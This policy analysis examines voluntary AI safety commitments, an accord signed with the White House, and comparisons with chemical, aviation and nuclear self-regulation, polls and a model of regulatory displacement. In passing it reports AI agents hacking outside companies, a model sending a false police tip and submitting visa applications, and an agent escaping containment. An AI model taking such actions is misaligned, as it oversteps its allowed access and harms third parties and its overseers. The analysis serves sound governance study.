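The original text had no deadlines either. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold a committee meeting by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

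Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, described it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". This defence is reasonable, because six competitors agreed within about a week while Congress was deadlocked, and their text leaves open turning the steps into law. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered, a point he develops in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

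Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, raised the main objection when he asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He said an audit would not stop further incidents, though he thought companies couldn't ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing. Musk, one of the signatories, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

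Trump's explanation for relying on the companies fits the first steps of the loop. "They're very complex," he said of the models, adding that it was very hard for an outsider to get into them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

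The omission matters because the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and a false public promise about safety might count as deception. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. But these laws don't cover dangerous conduct unless the company also misled someone, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise as general as having "robust internal controls".

It will also be hard to tell whether the accord changed anything. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even if all six meet the January deadline, some may only have renamed work they were already doing.

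### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The 2023 promises have a longer record. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House that July. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do and protect unreleased model weights from theft.

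*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring system to rate the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. This is worrying because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

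But the study measured only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and preferred not to describe how. High scores also reflect only disclosure. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they keep their commitments in a form that outsiders can verify.

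Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on all significant new public releases. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first version had been experimental. Critics called this a broken promise, but Google could answer that the promise didn't yet apply, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

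Later assessments looked at a second round of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. These explain how a company will measure severe risks and what it will do if they become too high. Most of the leading developers published one. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

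*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks specified how capable a model would have to become before the company paused development.

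The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, reached a similar conclusion in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Its panel gave no company more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than humans.

All three assessments relied mostly on what companies wrote or disclosed, so they can show that a promise was weak but not whether staff kept it. They also show that voluntary commitments had some effect, since companies published frameworks they might not otherwise have written. But companies' results varied widely, and those that did worst faced no penalty.

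### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

A promise to stop work is probably the most expensive one for a developer to keep. In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities.

The policy did influence what Anthropic released. In May 2025, the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic could still sell the model with those safeguards, which a pause would have prevented.

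In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had moved towards competitiveness instead of safety rules. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

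*TIME* reported that Anthropic retained a narrower promise, which was to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leaders would judge both conditions themselves.

Anthropic's argument about competition may well be right, but it also shows why a voluntary pause is fragile. The company could change the rule as soon as it thought it too burdensome, and no outsider could effectively object. Yew and Judge found that companies had cited immature tests as a reason not to pass binding laws, and here the same argument helped weaken a voluntary rule.

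OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility. In April 2025, it changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

Yet OpenAI did pause some training twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Altman said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training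 a model".

OpenAI has also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Unlike a general promise to be careful, these measures are specific enough for an outside assessor to test.

The pauses are good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of speed without a legal duty, but weaker evidence that it would do so for long. The September pause lasted 12 days, and OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to resume. OpenAI was already discussing safety with two of its main rivals, which may have made a short delay seem less risky.

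Publicity may have mattered too. On the day the companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu, 2026). According to Duball, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is accurate, OpenAI slowed down only after its failures became public, despite earlier warnings from its own staff.

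Anthropic had given up a different kind of pause, which could last until someone solved a difficult safety problem while competitors carried on. No frontier developer is known to have attempted that, so OpenAI's 12-day pause doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the pressure a longer one would create.

### How long companies took to notice

A company has to notice a problem before it can fix it, and outsiders have to hear about the problem before they can hold the company responsible. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

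Two months is a long time in the AI industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein counted six releases by AI companies in three months. At that rate, companies would have released about four new models in the two months before the police heard about the tip.

The police hadn't discovered the problem themselves because the tip had been marked as spam. That makes the case more troubling than its small consequences suggest. When an AI agent does something unwanted on a website, the site's owner may see only an odd message or a failed login. The developer has the records that would explain it, so the public often depends on the developer to check them.

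Anthropic investigated its models' behaviour and published what it found. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they hadn't acted as their developer intended. In October, it reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have disclosed less.

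But even when a developer is candid about what its search found, we can't tell how much it missed. A developer that looks carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so it may appear less safe. That gives a company with weaker principles a reason not to look. A rule that applied equally to all developers would reduce this disadvantage.

In one of the October cases, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first action by the Trump administration's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

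Reporting laws solve only part of the problem. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that took two months to notice a problem and reported it the next day would meet either one.

SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a false tip to the police would almost certainly fall outside it. To shorten the time before detection, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, keep records, and let someone outside the company inspect them.

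### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outsiders some of that access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce study how AI systems behave, and Goodfire examines how models work internally.

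An assessor inside the company can learn things that tests of a finished model would not reveal. Someone who could read internal messages and attend meetings might have learned of the warnings at OpenAI months before they reached a newspaper.

The right to publish may be even more important. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

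Whether a redaction is harmful depends on what it removes. Leaving out instructions for making a weapon protects the public, but a company can also protect itself by leaving out how many times a safeguard failed. Readers can at least see that something is missing and be suspicious. A delay is harder to judge, because a warning published after a model goes on sale may come too late to affect the decision it concerned.

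Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes METR's position look stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and, as Karpf stresses, the government behind them can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a damning report, but it can't stop a release, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR on afterwards. The same is true of OpenAI's four assessors. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits, but not to keep these particular assessors or give anyone this much access.

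Either company could therefore end its arrangement. Expelling an assessor just before a critical report would look terrible, but declining to renew an agreement a year later, perhaps citing a change in priorities, would attract much less attention. Assessors who depend on an invitation, as the UK institute does, may therefore soften a criticism or accept a delay.

Even official examiners can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. Assessors embedded in AI companies may be much better at finding problems, but they have less power to force fixes than those supervisors had.

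The arrangements could also count towards the Joint Commitment, which allows an external "auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore be able to name organisations that already work with them. Meta and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, would presumably have more to set up.

### Chemicals: rules without penalties

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after disasters. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. The association required its members to join, but it set no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes, and companies mostly assessed themselves.

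In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme using data on toxic emissions that US law required factories to report. They compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and type of business. Members tended to be dirtier to begin with and improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. Customers and neighbours couldn't easily tell them apart from sincere members. The same could happen with an AI accord if signing brings public trust and nobody outside the company sees the audit.

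A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) supported the finding on pollution. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. But in a separate paper, the two economists found that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent.

One explanation is that the two kinds of failure harm different people. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while slow pollution mostly harms neighbours. If that is right, an AI company's rules should hold best where a failure would hurt the company itself, such as the theft of its model weights. They should be less reliable where a failure would hurt strangers, such as when a criminal uses a model to commit fraud.

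### Aircraft: a regulator that didn't know enough

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a powerful public regulator isn't enough either. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. This saved money and drew on their knowledge of the aircraft. The employees owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

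The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful as it had first described, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work. It found that 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even though a public agency backed these private checks, the employees making them had reason to fear their employer.

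The FAA still had powers that no US agency has over AI models in general. It grounded the MAX for 20 months and made Boeing change the software before American airlines could fly it again. In 2020, Congress strengthened the agency's control over who does delegated work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with it. These steps came after the crashes, but they show what a regulator can do once it knows about a problem.

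### Nuclear power: peers with a regulator behind them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest of the three cases. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Every US company that runs a commercial nuclear reactor belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. They watch operators at work, look for weaknesses and help rate the plant. This is close to what Musk mocked as grading each other's homework, and it worked fairly well in the nuclear industry. Peers knew where to look, and a plant manager couldn't dismiss them as outsiders who didn't understand reactors.

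*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) explains why the companies took these visits seriously. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each utility therefore had a selfish reason to care how the worst operator performed. INPO presented its ratings to the assembled chief executives, so a poor performer was embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion mattered most. A bad rating could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

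Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees calls the NRC the "gorilla in the closet" because its power made INPO's advice hard to ignore.

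The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every nuclear plant, and INPO shares its findings with the agency. INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak openly. This secrecy would be much harder to defend if no public body could inspect the plants itself.

American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. Their output rose from less than 60 percent of the maximum possible that year to about 90 percent by the early 2000s. INPO was not the only cause of this improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules, and later changes in the electricity market rewarded companies for keeping reactors running. Both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

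| | Who checks? | Who sees the results? | What happens after a failure? | Which public regulator stands behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly the company itself | The company and its trade association | No explicit penalty | None that enforced the codes |
| Delegated certification at Boeing | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA can refuse approval or ground the aircraft | The FAA, which lacked key information |
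| INPO | Teams that include staff from other utilities | The operator, INPO and the NRC; fellow chief executives see the ratings | Peer pressure, higher insurance premiums and possible NRC action | The NRC, with inspectors at every plant |
| The Joint Commitment | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | No stated penalty | None at federal level |

AI companies have some of what made INPO work. They are few, and an incident at one can damage the reputation of all. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and these meetings could grow into a body that inspects its members. Six companies could start such inspections without waiting for Congress.

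But nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate areas with few or no competitors, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would see trade secrets worth billions of dollars. AI companies would therefore probably need independent inspectors, and a bad rating would then cause executives less shame than it did in the nuclear industry, where peers did the inspecting.

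The EU's AI Office, which can fine developers, is the nearest equivalent to the NRC, but it has no inspectors inside the companies. The evaluators who work inside them report to the public and the developers, and neither company has said that its evaluators answer to the office.

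## Do voluntary rules reduce the demand for public ones?

Assessors working inside AI companies could make the technology safer but also make governments less likely to appoint their own inspectors. Voters and officials might decide that the companies have the problem under control and turn their attention elsewhere. The public would then depend more on the companies' voluntary efforts, which would further reduce the demand for public rules.

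### Experiments on environmental promises

The best evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether modest promises by companies reduce support for much stricter laws.

Researchers asked people whether the government should take a drastic step, such as banning plastic food containers. They then asked them to suppose that companies had volunteered to do something milder, and repeated the question. They varied how much the companies promised (containers with 70 percent recycled content, or only 30 percent) and whether all companies or just half took part. The study covered six issues, including tuna fishing, insecticides and fuel efficiency.

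This table shows how many points support for the strict law fell on a 100-point scale. Most entries are ranges because each person considered three issues, and Malhotra and colleagues calculated the average fall separately for the first, second and third.

| Who answered | All companies, strong promise | All companies, weak promise | Half of companies, strong promise | Half of companies, weak promise |
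|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 20–21 | 13–16 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition | 17–19 | 10–13 | 1 | About 0 |
| 923 government officials | 11–12 | 7–10 | 2 at most | 2 at most |

A sample of 1,708 American adults reacted in much the same way, except that they made no clear distinction between strong and weak promises.

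The number of companies mattered far more than what they promised. The weak promise on cars was a minimum of 40 miles per gallon by 2020, when existing rules already required an average of 38 to 39 across new cars and light trucks. The researchers asked a second group of 608 officials about different levels of participation. Support for the strict law fell by 3 percentage points if three-quarters of companies joined, 6 if 95 percent did, and 11 if all did. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all companies took part. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all did.

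Shifts of this size can decide a close political contest. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of regulation won 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing. That fell to 4 percent when all companies made a strong promise and 16 percent when all made a weak one. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit of a strong promise by making a weak one.

Some of the fall in support is sensible, because a law requiring 60 miles per gallon achieves less if every car company has already promised 50. But it is worrying that people gave companies so much credit for promises that would change very little.

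These experiments probably overstate the effect in real politics. Participants were asked to imagine that companies would keep their promises, with no campaigner pointing out the loopholes and no news of a broken promise. The officials may also have been unusual, because only 9 percent of those invited to the first study took part, and three-quarters of those who did worked in local government.

### When a promise helps a law

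Company action can also increase demand for public rules. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and selling eggs from cage-free hens. They found that when companies announced such a change, public support for a law requiring it could rise, although the effect depended on people's politics.

One reason might be that the announcement draws attention to a problem people hadn't thought about. It may also weaken the argument that a law would be impractical, since a large company has just agreed to do what the law would require.

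The two sets of findings may be compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the companies' promises, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice. A promise could increase support for a law that requires what was promised and reduce support for a stricter one. If this holds for AI, a promise to hire outside auditors might help a bill that requires audits but hurt one that requires a licence. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies also differed in other ways.

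No published experiment seems to test whether AI companies' promises change support for AI laws. In the closest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary policies that differed in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

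People chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for regulation by governments over self-regulation by firms was only about a quarter as large. This preference appeared in the United States, Britain, Germany and China, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Many people may therefore care more about whether AI is safe than about who makes it safe. If so, companies that seem to offer safety could reduce demand for public rules.

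The evidence on trust is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a 2023 US survey, suggests that people who trust AI may be less willing to let the government intervene. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. If voluntary rules displace public ones mainly by making people trust the companies, that result suggests the effect is weak. Neither study can show whether a company's promise would change someone's views.

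### A model of the loop

A simple model illustrates when displacement would only weaken a regulator and when it would trap one, but all of its numbers are assumed.

Let C be public capacity, from 0 (none) to 1 (all the capacity the government needs). Next year's capacity is:

C next year = (1 − d)C + g(D − b(1 − C))

- d is obsolescence, the share of capacity lost each year as staff leave and tests go out of date.
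- D is the basic demand for public rules.
- b is displacement, or how much demand falls when company rules fill the space that public capacity leaves empty. That space is 1 − C.
- g is how strongly the government responds to the demand that remains.

Suppose that d is 0.3, g is 0.5 and D is 0.5. Capacity settles at 0.83 without displacement and at 0.5 if b is 0.4, which leaves the regulator two-fifths weaker. With displacement, capacity returns to 0.5 whether it starts at 0.1 or 0.9, so a bad decade doesn't weaken the regulator permanently.

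With demand raised to 0.7 and displacement to 0.8, there is a tipping point at 0.5. A government that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.39 after one year and 0.24 after ten. At the start, a one-off investment of just over 0.1 would have lifted it past the tipping point, but after ten years it needs about 0.26. The loop could therefore become harder to reverse the longer a government waits.

The same feedback also works upward. If a government's capacity starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.61 and keeps rising, because stronger public capacity leaves less room for company rules, which then displace less demand for public ones. A tipping point exists only if g times b is greater than d. If displacement is weaker than that, the loop still exists, but governments can recover from it.

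A scandal can lower the tipping point by raising demand. If demand rises from 0.7 to 0.75, the tipping point drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the government at 0.4 starts to grow. But it takes six years to get past 0.5, and if the public loses interest after two years, the decline resumes. Reforms that followed past disasters often created permanent bodies, which can keep working after attention fades.

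Dana and Nadler found that company promises could raise support for laws, in which case b would be negative. In the first example, setting b to −0.2 would leave capacity at about 0.88, slightly higher than with no company rules.

In the model, public capacity can also be weak without displacement. If demand is high (0.7) and company rules displace none of it, but the government barely responds (g = 0.1), capacity settles at 0.23. From outside, this government would look just like one caught in the loop, but persuading companies to stop making promises wouldn't help it. We have to look at demand to tell the two apart.

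### What Americans say they want

American demand for AI rules was high in mid-2026, after three years of voluntary commitments. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. They preferred mandatory standards both to no regulation, by 78 to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66 to 21.

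The institute favours regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. For example, the option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons, which few people would oppose. But other pollsters found much the same. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that four in five of 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. In a dispute over safety, 49 percent would give the government the final say, 16 percent would give it to the companies, and the rest were unsure.

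Verasight found that 43 percent of respondents thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. People this suspicious may be harder to win over with a promise than the respondents who were asked about tuna.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

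It is harder to tell whether demand has changed. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), published a few weeks after the first White House commitments, reported that 56 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent didn't. Later polls asked different questions, so they don't show a trend. The University of Maryland did repeat a question about requiring companies to disclose to the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions. Support was 72 percent in 2024 and 74 percent in the later survey. If voluntary commitments were greatly reducing demand for public rules, we would expect support to fall. But something else, such as AI's growing power and the publicity around it, could have raised support at the same time.

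These polls also came before the six companies signed the Joint Commitment in September, so they don't measure how people reacted to it. Even a large reaction would probably leave a majority in favour of public rules. If the commitment moved 11 percent of voters from required to voluntary reviews, matching the largest fall in the second group of officials, required reviews would still lead by 54 to 33 percent.

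The accord may have less effect than that because it doesn't cover the whole industry. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. But people in the experiments knew how many companies had joined, while someone who hears that the president has signed a deal with the big AI companies may assume it covers everyone. If the whole industry joins, as Zuckerberg wants, the accord could do more for safety and also displace more demand for a law.

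A pollster could test this cheaply by having a randomly chosen half of the sample read about the accord before answering. With 1,690 people, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the poll could detect an effect of 11 points but not one of 3. The survey should ask about both a law requiring the promised audits and a stricter law, since the accord might raise support for one and lower it for the other.

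### Why Congress has not acted

If public demand stayed high, something else must explain why Congress did not pass a federal law. Congress had dozens of bills to consider that would regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Lawmakers were also more willing to regulate after the summer's incidents, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that regulation might take some time. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards.

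The accord can't have caused the initial delay in Congress, which was already struggling to act in mid-September, about two weeks before the companies signed. It may have reduced the pressure to act afterwards. The Trump administration had also revoked its predecessor's safety requirements in January 2025, long before it could offer the accord in their place.

Voluntary programmes can be a result of weak political will as well as a cause of it. In the 1990s, American companies joined government programmes to cut greenhouse gas emissions when they faced no serious threat of regulation. A government that doesn't want to pass a law may welcome a voluntary agreement because the agreement gives it something to announce.

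Displacement could still be happening among officials, and polls of voters wouldn't detect it. The vice president has praised cooperation with companies as an alternative to regulation, which is the substitution that Malhotra and colleagues tested. If the accord reassured a few wavering senators, that could be enough to stop a bill that most voters wanted. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. The case for displacement would be stronger if a legislator had backed a bill in August, dropped it in October and cited the accord as the reason.

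Polls can also exaggerate how much demand reaches politicians. It is easy to tell a pollster that the government should review AI models, but few people may vote on the issue, while the companies have millions of dollars to spend on lobbying and elections. In the model, that would make g low, or D smaller than the polls suggest, even if voluntary rules displaced no demand.

### Overriding the states

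State legislatures have responded more than Congress has, and some members of Congress want to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

The draft Great American AI Act, a more balanced proposal from June 2026, would override state AI laws for three years but also require large developers to undergo outside assessments. It would also put some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

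A federal override of state rules can weaken public capacity even if everyone wants more regulation, because it takes away the states' power to respond. If state capacity becomes obsolete at 30 percent a year, as assumed in the model, it would fall by about two-thirds in three years without renewal. A federal regulator could make up for this loss, and one set of rules might be easier to enforce than fifty. The override is dangerous if it takes effect before its federal replacement works, or without one.

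Voters don't seem to be asking for state laws to be overridden. That idea got the weakest support of those tested in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

State laws are some of the best evidence against the idea that voluntary rules displace public ones. California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, 16 months after companies had promised to do so in Seoul. The voluntary rule seems to have served as a draft for the public one, much as Jade Leung predicted in 2018. The law also fits Dana and Nadler's finding, since it required roughly what companies had already agreed to do.

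Public rules can also shape voluntary ones. Illinois made outside audits compulsory for large developers in July 2026, and two months later the companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. Those covered by the Illinois law were partly promising what they would soon have to do anyway.

But the states might have gone further without company promises. California removed the commission and its standards from SB 813 before passing it, and SB 53 relies heavily on frameworks that the companies write themselves. Voluntary rules may displace public ones by making laws weaker, which is harder to see than a bill that fails. The accord is also only ten weeks old. In early 2027, Virginia's legislators may consider licensing AI auditors, and opponents could then argue that the companies have already solved the problem.

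### The European investigations

The European Commission responded to the same incidents by moving towards enforcement. According to Stanciuc, it could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026 over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. It had not opened any by 6 December.

Both companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and handed over documents voluntarily, but their cooperation didn't remove officials' appetite for enforcement.

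The contrast with Washington doesn't isolate the effect of voluntary rules. The EU had passed its law in 2024, and its enforcement powers took effect just as the incidents were becoming public, so the Commission didn't have to agree on a new law as Congress did. In the model's terms, the EU may have been above a tipping point and the United States below it. Or there may be no tipping point, and the EU may just have started earlier.

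The investigations could make the EU better at overseeing AI companies. Staff who spend a year working out how an AI agent escaped will learn about testing and containment, and the next developer they question will find it harder to mislead them. But if the companies won the legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers the incidents, the AI Office would lose much of its authority over models still in testing. European legislators would then have to decide whether to extend the law to that stage or rely on the companies' own rules.
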